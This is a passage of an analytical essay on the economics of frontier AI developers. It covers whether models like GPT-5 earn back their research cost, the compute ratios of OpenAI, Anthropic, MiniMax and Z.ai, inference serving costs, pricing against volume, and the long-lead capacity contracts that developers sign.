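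The estimates come from a March 2026 revision, in which Sevilla and colleagues raised their inference figure and cut their marketing figure after finding that the latter included inference for free users. The change lowers the gross margin, which subtracts inference but not marketing. It partly cancels out in the operating margin, which subtracts both.

They then compared the $2 billion of gross profit with OpenAI's research spending before GPT-5's release. They estimated that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025, including $8.3 billion on computing and $4.6 billion on staff pay. They counted only the spending from the release of OpenAI's earlier model o3 on 16 April to the release of GPT-5 on 7 August, and assigned 35% of the year's total, or about $5 billion, to this period. GPT-5 therefore returned about 40 cents of gross profit for each dollar of research spending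 in that period, a k of 0.4.

The 35% looks too high. If spending grew steadily by a factor of 2.3 a year, the assumed rate, about 29% of the year's total fell between those dates. That would put the research cost at $4.3 billion, still more than twice the gross profit.

OpenAI's audited accounts, which became public after the revision, put its 2025 gross margin at 43%, near the top of the estimated range, and its research and development spending at $19.2 billion, well above the estimate. On those figures, GPT-5 earned about $2.6 billion of gross profit against about $5.5 billion of research spending, a k of just under 0.5. The errors in the two estimates largely offset each other, and GPT-5 still falls well short of earning back its research cost.

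### Assigning research to one model

Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clean way to decide which research belongs to GPT-5. OpenAI had worked on reasoning models such as o1 and o3 before April, and GPT-5 benefited from that work, so a fuller count would raise its cost. But the $5 billion also includes all of OpenAI's research in the period it covers, whether or not it contributed to GPT-5, and OpenAI will use some of what it learned in later models. During GPT-5's four months on sale, OpenAI was also developing GPT-5.1, whose revenue the study counts but whose cost it mostly leaves out.

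Extending the period to include the three months after OpenAI released GPT-5.2 adds about $2 billion in gross profit, for a total of $4 billion. But it probably adds development costs too, because GPT-5.2 appears to be a substantially new model, which OpenAI hurried out in response to competitors. If it took two more months of research at current rates, the combined cost rises above $7 billion. Sevilla and colleagues thought that another three months of sales might close the gap. At OpenAI's February 2026 gross profit of $0.7 billion a month, it would take a little over four months.

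Reuse is the main reason to think that the study is too harsh, since research that helps the next model keeps its value after the current one is replaced. But if a model passes on part of its cost, it should also take on part of its predecessor's. Suppose half of each model's research carries over to the next, a new model arrives every four months, and research spending grows 2.3-fold a year, or about a third in four months. GPT-5 would pass on $2.5 billion and inherit about $1.9 billion, so its cost would fall from $5 billion to $4.4 billion. Moving costs between models doesn't reduce total research spending. Reuse saves money only if it lets the developer spend less on the next model than it otherwise would, which lowers g.

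### The same test on company accounts

Dividing a company's gross profit in one year by its research spending the year before gives k for the whole company, without assigning research to particular models. OpenAI spent $7.8 billion on research and development in 2024 and made $5.6 billion of gross profit in 2025, both audited, so k was 0.71. Its research spending in 2025 was 2.46 times the 2024 amount, so g was 2.46. With these values, (k − g)D is a loss of $13.6 billion, which is what OpenAI lost in 2025 before marketing and administration.

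OpenAI's forecasts imply revenue of about $35 billion for 2026. If its gross margin stayed at 43%, it would make about $15 billion of gross profit, or 0.78 times the $19.2 billion it spent on research in 2025 (k = 0.78). It would need a margin of about 55% to recover that spending in full. By this measure, Amodei's claim that each model is profitable did not hold for OpenAI in 2025, and it holds for 2026 only if the company's margin rises that much.

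Anthropic's figures look much better. Epoch AI cites a press report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, its revenue was $33.3 billion and its total compute expense was $18.8 billion (company-stated, unaudited). Subtracting all of that expense, including compute not used to serve customers, leaves $14.4 billion. Cloud partners' fees reduce this. If they took a tenth of revenue, about $11 billion would be left, and k would be at least 2.7 with three months of the year remaining.

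That figure is probably too high, because some of the models Anthropic sold in 2026 came from research done that year. If half of its 2026 compute went to research, and the research compute from the first half of the year is also charged against that year's sales, gross profit rises to about $20.5 billion because less compute went to customers. But research cost rises to about $8.6 billion, and k falls to 2.4. Including researchers' pay would lower k further, though pay would have to more than double the research cost to bring k down to 1.

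In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic describes the measurements it has started to publish of how it divides its computing. Regular figures of this kind would replace the assumed half. Amodei's description fits Anthropic in 2026 but not OpenAI in 2025, and this contrast is too large to depend on that assumption.

For k to hold steady, gross profit has to grow as fast as research spending did the year before. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that the combined run-rate revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and grew from $30 billion to $105 billion in roughly the first eight months of 2026. The two companies' compute spending grows three- to fourfold a year, so their revenue had kept pace up to August, although the growth of both companies has since slowed.

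### How long a model has to pay

A model pays back its cost if

gross profit per month × months at the front > development cost

where "at the front" means the time during which customers have no clearly better alternative. At GPT-5's estimated margin of 30%, OpenAI made about $0.45 billion a month, so GPT-5 needed 11 months to repay $5 billion and had four. The estimate is sensitive to the margin.

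| Gross margin on $6bn of revenue over four months | Gross profit per month | Months to repay $5bn |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $0.38 billion | 13 |
| 30% | $0.45 billion | 11 |
| 45% | $0.68 billion | 7 |

Even at the top of the range, GPT-5 needed nearly twice as long as it had to earn back its development cost. To do so in four months at a 30% margin, OpenAI would have needed sales of about $4.2 billion a month, nearly three times its actual sales. With a gross profit of $40 million a year, Fennick needs 21 months to earn back the cost of a model that took $70 million to develop, or about 10 months if its sales double at the same margin.

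Rivals can shorten the time a model has to earn back its development cost. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5's underlying model within three months, according to Sevilla and colleagues, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 soon after. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, also compete for customers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the best of them have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026, on an index that combines many tests. That gap is similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Customers satisfied with a model as capable as those from four months ago can therefore often pay much less, and prices per token fall over time anyway.

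Followers also spend less to catch up. A developer at the front has to try many ideas to find the few that work. A follower can learn from publications and rumours which ideas worked, or train its model on a leading model's output, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 13 million exchanges.

A model can keep selling after it loses the lead. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026, even though its models compared less well with competitors' during that quarter. Business customers who have built software around a model, or signed contracts, take time to switch. Most of GPT-5's users also stayed with ChatGPT and started using GPT-5.2, so OpenAI kept their subscriptions, although GPT-5 had closed if each model is treated as a separate company, as Amodei does. The GPT-5 study is therefore strict in counting only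 four months of earnings, and Sevilla and colleagues themselves argue that a model that loses money can still be a good investment if it wins customers and helps the developer raise money for the next one.

A developer can also keep improving a model without starting again. The best public evidence comes from pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before post-training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. One would expect this if Anthropic spent little on new pretraining and improved the models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens what worked. If so, Anthropic spread the cost of one round of pretraining over three releases.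 The same report gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 149 and GPT-4.5 a score of 137, even though GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining loss.

### Where the research money goes

Amodei's tenfold growth in development cost is based on the idea that each new model needs a much larger training run. But the final run is often the smaller part of the cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, measured the final run's share of research compute at three companies.

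| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Z.ai and MiniMax reported their own research spending, and the other totals are Epoch AI's estimates. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending with the models it released one quarter later, because developers pay for research some months before a release. They estimated the cost of each training run by dividing its number of calculations by a chip's speed and multiplying the resulting chip-hours by an hourly rental price. They assumed that chips run at 15% to 35% of their top speed for most training and slower for reinforcement learning, and that a chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

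The share of MiniMax's development compute spending that went to final training runs depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, the share falls to about 12%, close to the other two companies' shares. Three companies are a small sample, and only OpenAI was at the frontier, but final runs took less than a quarter of the total at each.

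Anthropic supplied a second piece of evidence in December 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, published the company's pretraining results over time. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, was answering a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that developers use such results to set shared limits on progress. Kaplan also stated that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that set new records, Radar Digital reports. (An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication.)

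backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the company has clarified that the count includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more. Nesov also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI both continue pretraining from earlier models, which would be another form of reuse.

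A training run of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $225 million by Denain and Wu's method. That is about 112 million chip-hours at $2 an hour, with chips running at a quarter of their top speed. Their ranges for speed and price put the cost between $120 million and $560 million. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so a run made up mostly of it could cost more than $1 billion. A $225 million run would be a little over 1% of Anthropic's compute expense for the first nine months of 2026.

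Final runs therefore explain little of the growth in development cost, and g would stay well above 1 even if they stopped growing. For example, a developer might spend $100 million on research compute, including $10 million on final runs. If spending on final runs stays the same and everything else grows fourfold, the total reaches $370 million, so g is 3.7. If final runs make up 23% of the initial total, the highest share that Denain and Wu found, g is still 3.3. If instead the $10 million spent on final runs grows tenfold and everything else stays the same, g is only 1.9. For total development cost to level off, developers would have to stop adding experiments as well as stop building bigger models.

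Better algorithms don't clearly lower g either. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, credits them with much of the recent improvement in models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. He expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much, but he still describes compute as an important foundation for that research. If each experiment becomes more productive, a developer has a reason to run more of them. Better algorithms also make it cheaper to match a leading model once its methods are known, so they can shorten the time it stays ahead. A developer could end up with smaller training runs but rising total research spending, and have less time to earn that money back.

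*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company's compute spending grew from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, although part of the increase paid for serving customers. Fourfold growth makes the company's losses much easier to bear than the tenfold growth in Amodei's examples would. With a k of 2 and a full year between spending and earning, a developer loses $2 for each dollar of the previous year's development cost at fourfold growth, compared with $8 at tenfold growth.

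Growth at this rate cannot continue for long. Developers can expand faster than the supply of chips only by taking a larger share of it. After that, chip production would have to speed up. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI equipment and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so faster production would require dramatic changes in the economy. Anthropic now spends close to $40 billion a year on compute, and two more years of fourfold annual growth would take that to about $640 billion.

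## How demand for inference turns computing capacity into revenue

Computing capacity brings in revenue only when it is used to answer paying customers' requests. A cluster earns nothing while it trains models. Once a model is trained, the developer copies its parameters onto servers set aside for inference, which may use the same chips that trained the model or similar ones.

Server capacity limits the revenue a model can bring in. A developer that can process 40 million tokens an hour can sell no more than that, however many people want to use the model. If customers want only 10 million, the idle servers still cost almost as much as the busy ones.

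### The compute ratio as a product

The compute ratio depends partly on how the developer divides its chips and partly on what customers pay:

compute ratio = share of compute spending used for serving × revenue per dollar of serving compute

Serving spending cancels out on the right-hand side, so the equation always holds. Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, puts Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $2.7 billion for serving and $4.1 billion for research, and its revenue at $4.5 billion. Serving took 2.7/6.8, or 0.40, of compute spending, and each dollar of serving compute came with 4.5/2.7, or $1.67, of revenue. The compute ratio is the product of these two figures, 4.5/6.8, or 0.66.

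These figures predate the audited accounts, which show slightly higher revenue and about $0.6 billion more compute expense, giving a ratio of about 0.62. Epoch AI inferred the $2.7 billion from a reported gross margin of 40%, so that figure may include direct costs other than computing.

Downing (2026) estimates from Anthropic's prospectus that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers (*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). The table applies the equation to four companies.

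| Company and period | Share used for serving | Revenue per dollar of serving compute | Compute ratio | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 0.40 | $1.67 | 0.66 | Press-reported |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | under 0.33 | over $5.40 | 1.82 | Company-stated totals, estimated split |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 0.5 | about $1.50 | 0.76 | Audited revenue, estimated split |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 0.21 | $1.39 | 0.29 | Listing documents |
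| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 0.05 | $3.00 | 0.14 | Listing documents |

Z.ai has the lowest compute ratio in the table, although it earned more revenue per dollar of inference spending than OpenAI, MiniMax or Anthropic did in 2025. It spent $183 million on research compute and $9 million on inference. Its price per request looks healthy, but its sales were too low relative to its research spending.

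Anthropic's ratio nearly tripled between 2025 and the first half of 2026 while the share of compute used for serving fell. All of the improvement came from revenue per dollar of serving compute, which more than tripled. Fuller servers, more efficient chips and software, and more sales of expensive models could each have contributed, but it isn't possible to tell from the published totals how much each did.

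Part of the jump may come from differences in what the estimates count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites a report that Anthropic paid cloud partners $360 million of its revenue in 2025. If the $2.7 billion includes those payments, revenue per dollar of serving compute was $1.92 that year. The 2026 estimate may also leave out free users. If serving them took as much compute as serving paying customers, revenue per dollar in 2026 would fall to about $2.70, still well above the 2025 level.

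If the 2026 split held into the third quarter, the apparent return on Anthropic's research would barely change. Allocating a third of compute to serving, instead of the half assumed earlier, raises both gross profit and research cost, so k is 2.35 instead of 2.4.

Moving chips from research to serving raises the compute ratio only if sales rise. Fennick has $60 million of serving compute, $70 million of research compute and $100 million in sales. Its ratio is the share of compute used for serving times revenue per dollar of serving compute, or 0.46 × 1.67 = 0.77. Suppose it moves $15 million of research compute to serving. If customers buy the added capacity at the same rate as before, sales rise to $125 million and the ratio to 0.58 × 1.67 = 0.96. If no customers come, the share used for serving still rises to 0.58, but revenue per dollar of serving compute falls to $1.33. The ratio stays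 at 0.77, and Fennick has about a fifth less research compute.

### What a million tokens cost to serve

Calculating the cost of serving a model starts with the hourly cost of running a server. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic paid between $1.50 and $2.50 an hour in 2024 for computing power equal to one Nvidia H100. At $2, a server that costs $100 an hour has the power of about 50 H100s, or about 20 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, each of which Epoch AI counts as 2.53 H100s.

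The next quantity is the number of tokens the server produces in that hour. Chips can process the tokens of a request together, but they have to read the model's parameters from memory again for each token of the answer, so output is more expensive than input. Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input on each of the three models whose prices Sacra lists. It charges less for input that a customer sends repeatedly, because the server can reuse its earlier calculations.

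Reading a model's parameters for one request at a time wastes most of a chip's capacity, so servers process many requests together, which is called batching. For example, a server that costs $100 an hour and produces 100 tokens a second for a single request would make 360,000 tokens an hour, at a cost of $278 per million. If it handled 560 requests at once and produced 50 tokens a second for each, it would make about 100 million tokens an hour, at a cost of about $1 per million.

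In this example each user waits twice as long for an answer, so developers have to trade cost against speed. Memory also limits the size of a batch, because the server has to store the text of every open request in a form it can reuse. Long documents and long-running agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) take up more memory, so fewer requests fit in each batch.

The server produces tokens at $1 per million only if enough requests arrive to fill it. At 40% use, the rent is still $100 but the server produces only 40 million tokens, so each million costs $2.50.

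A developer that promises quick answers will find it hard to keep its servers busy all day. Office workers send most of their requests during working hours, so a developer with enough servers for the busiest hour has too many at night. If customers want 100 million tokens in the busiest hour and 40 million in an average one, servers that can just meet the peak run at 40% of capacity over the day. Developers try to use the idle capacity. Anthropic discounts work that doesn't need an immediate answer, Sacra reports, and it schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs, according to a person quoted in Axios' *AI's compute wars*.

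Extra demand costs almost nothing to serve while servers are partly empty, but once they are full, the developer needs more of them. Suppose customers pay $3 per million tokens. At 40% use, the $100-an-hour server earns $120 an hour, or $1.20 for each dollar of serving compute. At 80% it earns $240, or $2.40 per dollar, with no more spending on chips. A developer's accounts can therefore improve very quickly as demand fills capacity it already rents, and worsen just as fast if demand falls short.

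### Tokens that nobody pays for

Free users take up capacity without adding revenue, so paying customers have to cover the cost of serving them too. The cost per million paid tokens is

hourly cost ÷ (tokens per hour at full use × use of capacity × share of tokens that customers pay for)

For the $100 server, with hourly output in millions of tokens, the formula gives these costs.

| Use of capacity | No free tokens | A quarter free | Half free |
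|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.00 | $1.33 | $2.00 |
| 70% | $1.43 | $1.90 | $2.86 |
| 40% | $2.50 | $3.33 | $5.00 |

A price of $3 per million tokens easily covers the cost of a fully used server, even if half the tokens are free. At 40% use, the price does not cover the cost if a quarter or more of the tokens are free.

OpenAI is probably between the middle and right-hand columns. If free users take 40% to 50% of its inference computing, as Sevilla and colleagues estimated for 2025, revenue per paid token has to be 1.7 to 2 times the cost of serving it to cover free use as well. Anthropic depends less on consumers. Customers who pay by use provided $26.3 billion, or 79%, of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscribers provided the rest, according to Sacra's digest of the amended prospectus.

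A subscriber can also cost more to serve than they pay. Someone who pays $20 a month and uses 10 million tokens costs $10 to serve on a full server and $25 on one running at 40% of capacity. Usage caps limit these losses and save the most money when servers are busy.

Free use can still pay for itself if enough free users later subscribe, or if advertisers pay to reach them. The table's last column would then overstate the cost, because some free tokens would bring in revenue. OpenAI has begun to show advertisements in ChatGPT's free version and in Go, a cheaper subscription. It says its advertising sales are growing rapidly but hasn't published a figure that can be compared with the cost of serving free users.

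### Price against volume

When the price of a token halves, customers must use twice as many tokens for revenue to stay the same. If the price falls by 30%, they must use 43% more. In general, if the price falls by a fraction d, usage must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − d).

Holding gross profit steady takes more. The table starts with a developer that sells 100 million tokens an hour at $4 per million. Its servers are full and cost $1 per million tokens to run.

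| Per hour | Starting point | Price halves, usage doubles | Price halves, usage triples | Price and cost halve, usage doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens sold (million) | 100 | 200 | 300 | 200 |
| Revenue | $400 | $400 | $600 | $400 |
| Serving cost | $100 | $200 | $300 | $100 |
| Gross profit | $300 | $200 | $300 | $300 |
| Revenue per dollar of serving compute | $4 | $2 | $2 | $4 |

Suppose a developer earns $400 in revenue on $100 of serving compute, for a gross profit of $300, and then halves its price. If the cost per token stays the same, usage has to triple to keep gross profit at $300, and revenue per dollar of serving compute still halves. That ratio holds steady only if the cost per token falls as fast as the price.

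Serving AI models is getting cheaper. Jason Li found, in work listed in Epoch AI's *Publications*, that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Each unit of computing power could therefore handle about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. If the cost of a unit of computing power stays the same, prices could fall by a little over 40% without reducing revenue per dollar spent on serving compute. A developer that keeps renting older chips under long contracts would get less of that benefit.

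Customers also have to use 4.6 times as many tokens to fill that capacity. They appeared to be doing so in May 2026, when, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Emberson and Sevilla found that token demand was growing much faster than supply.

Prices are falling too. Sacra describes OpenAI's price cuts for software developers as aggressive. In the week ending 18 August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth by tokens processed on OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many companies' models. OpenRouter warns that token volume does not translate directly into spending, and the table of prices and volumes shows how much the two can diverge.

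Anthropic charges very different prices for different models. Sacra lists these prices per million tokens.

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 |

If a customer moves a tenth of its work from Opus to Fable, its bill rises by 15% even if it uses the same number of tokens. Anthropic's average price per token can therefore rise while it cuts the price of every model, or fall faster than its list prices if customers switch to Sonnet.

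Nolan reports Anthropic's estimate that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. This implies that the average price fell by about 3.4% and that sales would have grown 52% instead of 47% at the old prices. Usage needed to rise only 3.5% to offset the lower prices, so volume affected revenue far more than price did that quarter.

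The estimate may understate how much the cuts will cost later. If some took effect partway through the third quarter, their full cost won't appear until the fourth. The estimate also probably omits revenue lost when customers switched to cheaper Claude models or to competitors, because neither change requires Anthropic to lower a price.

Agents are the main reason to expect volume to grow faster than prices fall. An agent that reads a collection of code, edits files and runs tests may call the model many times for one task. Sacra notes that spending can grow with the number and length of tasks even if the number of users stays the same. This also makes customers' bills harder to predict.

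### Moving chips between research and serving

Estimates of how developers divide their computing are rough. Epoch AI estimates an equal split for OpenAI in 2025, which matches the spending estimates of Sevilla and colleagues. Inference's share may be smaller, since OpenAI's audited accounts record only about 38% of its payments to Microsoft as cost of revenue or marketing. The estimates and the accounts could both be right if a larger share of the computing from OpenAI's other suppliers went to inference.

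Training and inference run on the same kinds of chips, so a developer can often switch a group of chips between the two by loading different software, though several things limit this.

Thousands of chips must exchange results after every small step when training a large model, so they need very fast connections. A group of chips serving a model only needs to be large enough to hold it, and the groups hardly communicate with one another. A developer can therefore split a training cluster into many serving groups, but can't combine serving groups in several buildings into one large training cluster, because the connections between buildings are too slow.

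Memory limits the use of training chips for inference. A chip that calculates quickly but has little memory may do well in training, where many chips share the model, and badly at serving long requests, where each user's text takes up memory. Location matters too, because training can run anywhere with enough power, but some customers need quick responses or require their data to stay in a particular country.

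Older chips are less useful for both training and inference. According to Epoch AI, an H100 or the similar H200 uses 1,453 watts, including its share of the surrounding equipment, while a GB200 uses 2,090 watts and does 2.53 times as many calculations. The newer chip therefore does about 1.75 times as much work per watt, at least in theory. In a building with a fixed power supply, an older chip uses electricity that a newer one could use more efficiently. Developers can still run smaller models or experiments on older chips, and those with long rental contracts have little choice but to find a use for them.

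Anthropic has an extra difficulty because it rents several kinds of chip. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 chips made up about half of Anthropic's computing capacity, measured by power, at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 35% to 70%. Software that runs well on Trainium2 needs changes to run well on Google's or Nvidia's chips. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic built to assign work to different chips across its cloud suppliers. According to the prospectus, this took "years of significant investment". Such software lets Anthropic use its chips more flexibly, but it can't add memory to a chip or connect two distant buildings.

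Contracts can also stop a developer from reassigning chips. When Amazon or Google sells Claude through its own cloud, the chips used to serve those customers may be outside Anthropic's control, even though Anthropic pays for them. Epoch AI estimates that this use accounted for about 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025, or about a quarter of the compute it used for serving.

Microsoft pays for the machines on which it sells OpenAI's models, and Epoch AI estimates that their capacity is up to a quarter that of OpenAI's own fleet. OpenAI used to receive 20% of the resulting revenue, but under terms the companies renegotiated in April 2026 it receives none. These machines therefore now add neither revenue nor spending to OpenAI's compute ratio.

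### What research gives up

When customers are waiting, a developer that uses a server for research loses sales in addition to paying the server's rent. At a price of $3 per million tokens, the $100 server can generate $300 of tokens an hour, so each busy hour spent on research costs $300 in lost sales. At night, when the server would otherwise be idle, the same work costs little more than electricity.

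Experiments and data generation are the easiest work to postpone. Researchers can pause a small experiment and resume it later. Much of the data they need consists of answers from existing models, and generating those answers is inference, which can run on scattered serving chips. A large training run is harder to fit into hours of low demand because it needs many connected chips at once and every interruption delays the finished model. Final runs use only a minority of research compute, so a developer can in principle move much of its research to those hours.

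The harm from taking chips from researchers comes later, when the next model is late or less capable. If Fennick uses the $15 million of chips from the earlier example to serve new customers, its operating loss falls from $60 million to $35 million. Renting extra chips instead would cut the loss only to $50 million. Moving the chips makes this year's accounts look $15 million better because Fennick's researchers had 21% less computing. A competitor that kept its researchers supplied may be ahead by the time the accounts are published.

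Anthropic's compute shortages have affected customers as well as researchers. Axios reports that Anthropic's servers could not keep up with demand before it went public, so paying customers faced outages and usage limits, including tighter caps at peak hours. OpenAI responded by announcing that it would double its own limits. If these shortages came in the first half of 2026, Anthropic was turning away paid use while more than two-thirds of its compute went to purposes other than serving customers. It may have chosen to protect research, or much of its research hardware may have been unsuitable for serving customers.

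A developer can also rent more capacity. Anthropic uses expensive short-term capacity when demand or research needs exceed what it has under long contracts, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). Part of its $5.0 billion bill for short-term compute in the third quarter therefore let it meet customer demand and research needs without cutting either.

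### Evidence on what customers will pay

Anthropic's best evidence of demand is the growth in spending by its existing customers. It reported net revenue retention of about 900% at the end of September 2026, meaning that its customers from a year earlier, including those who had since cut their spending or left, were together paying about nine times as much.

Anthropic's total revenue in the third quarter was 12.3 times that of a year earlier. If Anthropic compared the same two quarters to calculate retention, customers it already had a year earlier provided about 73% of its third-quarter revenue and new ones the rest. Most of its growth would then have come from existing customers spending much more.

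A retention figure of 900% partly reflects how little these customers spent in 2025, when many were probably still running trials. It is also slow to show changes in spending. A customer that paid $100 in the third quarter of 2025 and $900 in both the second and third quarters of 2026 has a retention of 900%, although its spending has stopped growing.

The number of large customers is a better sign that the spending is broad. Rijo gives the company's customer counts, grouped by the revenue each customer brought in over the twelve months to September.

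| Revenue over twelve months | Number of customers |
|---|---|
| $100,000 or more | more than 11,900 |
| More than $1 million | more than 1,900 |
| More than $10 million | about 250 |

Each row includes the customers in the rows below it. The 11,900 largest customers provided $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers provided the rest, an average of about $230 each. Sacra reports that the five largest customers accounted for about 25% of revenue over nine months but 21% in the third quarter, so Anthropic depended less on a few buyers even as its growth slowed.

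Few of these customers have committed to future spending. Most pay by use and could spend less next month. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, up from $10.8 billion in June but less than its third-quarter sales.

Anthropic may also lose some revenue by enforcing its own rules. EconoTimes reports that customers the company identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic doesn't expect to lose all of that revenue, but says stricter enforcement could slow its growth.

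Many companies complain about the cost of AI. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, in which 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". A consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. That story is second-hand and anonymous, and the amount seems high, given that Anthropic's revenue from all customers averaged $3.9 billion a month in the second quarter.

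The Bain result isn't a measure of how much those companies will spend next. Saving money is only one reason to buy AI, and a company may complain about its bill because its employees use the product heavily. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, after Axios published these complaints. But companies that find the bill too high can look for a cheaper supplier before they give up on AI. Sacra reports that Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its model spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market. The coding company Cursor built one of its models on an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

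Growth can stop quickly at a single developer. OpenAI's run-rate revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months earlier and roughly 20% below what the company had expected. The figure comes from anonymous sources in the Wall Street Journal, as summarised in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The report attributes the plateau at least partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. One early tester preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding but praised GPT-6.2's ability to operate a computer.

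GPT-6.2's reception can explain the plateau only in the weeks after the model's release. Competition probably explains more of it. Google's Neon model has been gaining customers on OpenRouter since late November, but Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, in early December, too late to affect the November figure. OpenAI answered that its business was becoming more diversified and that run-rate revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter. That claim is consistent with the flat total because the doubling came before the plateau. If business sales kept growing in October and November, other sales must have fallen.

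OpenAI's revenue can rise next quarter even if its run rate stays flat. At a run rate of $50 billion a year, OpenAI would bring in $12.5 billion a quarter, 25% more than the $10 billion it booked in the third quarter, because the run rate had already risen by the end of September. If the run rate stays at $50 billion, quarterly revenue growth would not reach zero until the first quarter of 2027.

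Total spending on AI models was still growing in the autumn, and much of the increase went to Anthropic. Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion in July to about $81 billion at the end of October. Adding OpenAI's $50 billion gives about $131 billion, a quarter more than the combined $105 billion that You and Bye found about two months earlier. The two companies count sales differently, but the increase is too large for that to explain.

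A developer's own share is more useful to it than the total. OpenAI's expected run rate was about $62 billion, so its sales are about $1 billion a month lower than expected. If it rented enough chips to serve the sales it expected and cannot use the spare ones for anything else, the shortfall lowers both its revenue per dollar of serving compute and its compute ratio by 20%.

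## Why developers commit to capacity before they know the demand

AI developers have to commit to computing capacity before they know the demand because a new data centre takes more than a year to deliver, while demand for AI models can change within weeks. OpenAI, for example, had to arrange its capacity long before it could know that its sales in late 2026 would fall about 20% short of its plan.

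### How long capacity takes to arrive

The wait depends mostly on whether somebody has already built the data centre.

| Agreement | Date | Capacity arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic rents SpaceX's existing data centres | May 2026 | From May 2026 |
| Anthropic leases about 401 megawatts in Kentucky from the data-centre developer TeraWulf | July 2026 | Late 2027 to early 2028 |
| OpenAI takes up to 8 gigawatts in Pike County, Ohio | August 2026 | First 0.8 gigawatts by 2028 |
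| Anthropic orders more capacity on Google's AI chips | By October 2026 | 2028 to 2031 |

*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives the SpaceX dates, and an earlier Cape Fear Advisors article gives the Kentucky dates. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) describes the Ohio site, and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes the order for Google's chips.

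Shortages of chips, power and buildings delay new capacity. *OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元* (鲍 and 张), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said supply could meet only about 70% of demand. The chip company Broadcom plans to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip in its 2027 financial year, but it says that land, power and finished buildings will determine when the capacity opens. Sites that already have permits and a large grid connection are scarce, so a developer can't solve this by buying empty land.

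Builders also want a signed customer before they start, because they borrow much of the money and lenders want contracted rent that will repay them. A developer that wants new capacity in 2028 therefore usually has to commit in 2026 to paying for it, and it takes on much of the risk that demand will fall short.

### What the contracts require

Anthropic states the terms of its largest cloud contracts in its amended prospectus. The table uses Zinner's account of how each contract can end, and the amounts and dates from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

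| Supplier | Amount | Term | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
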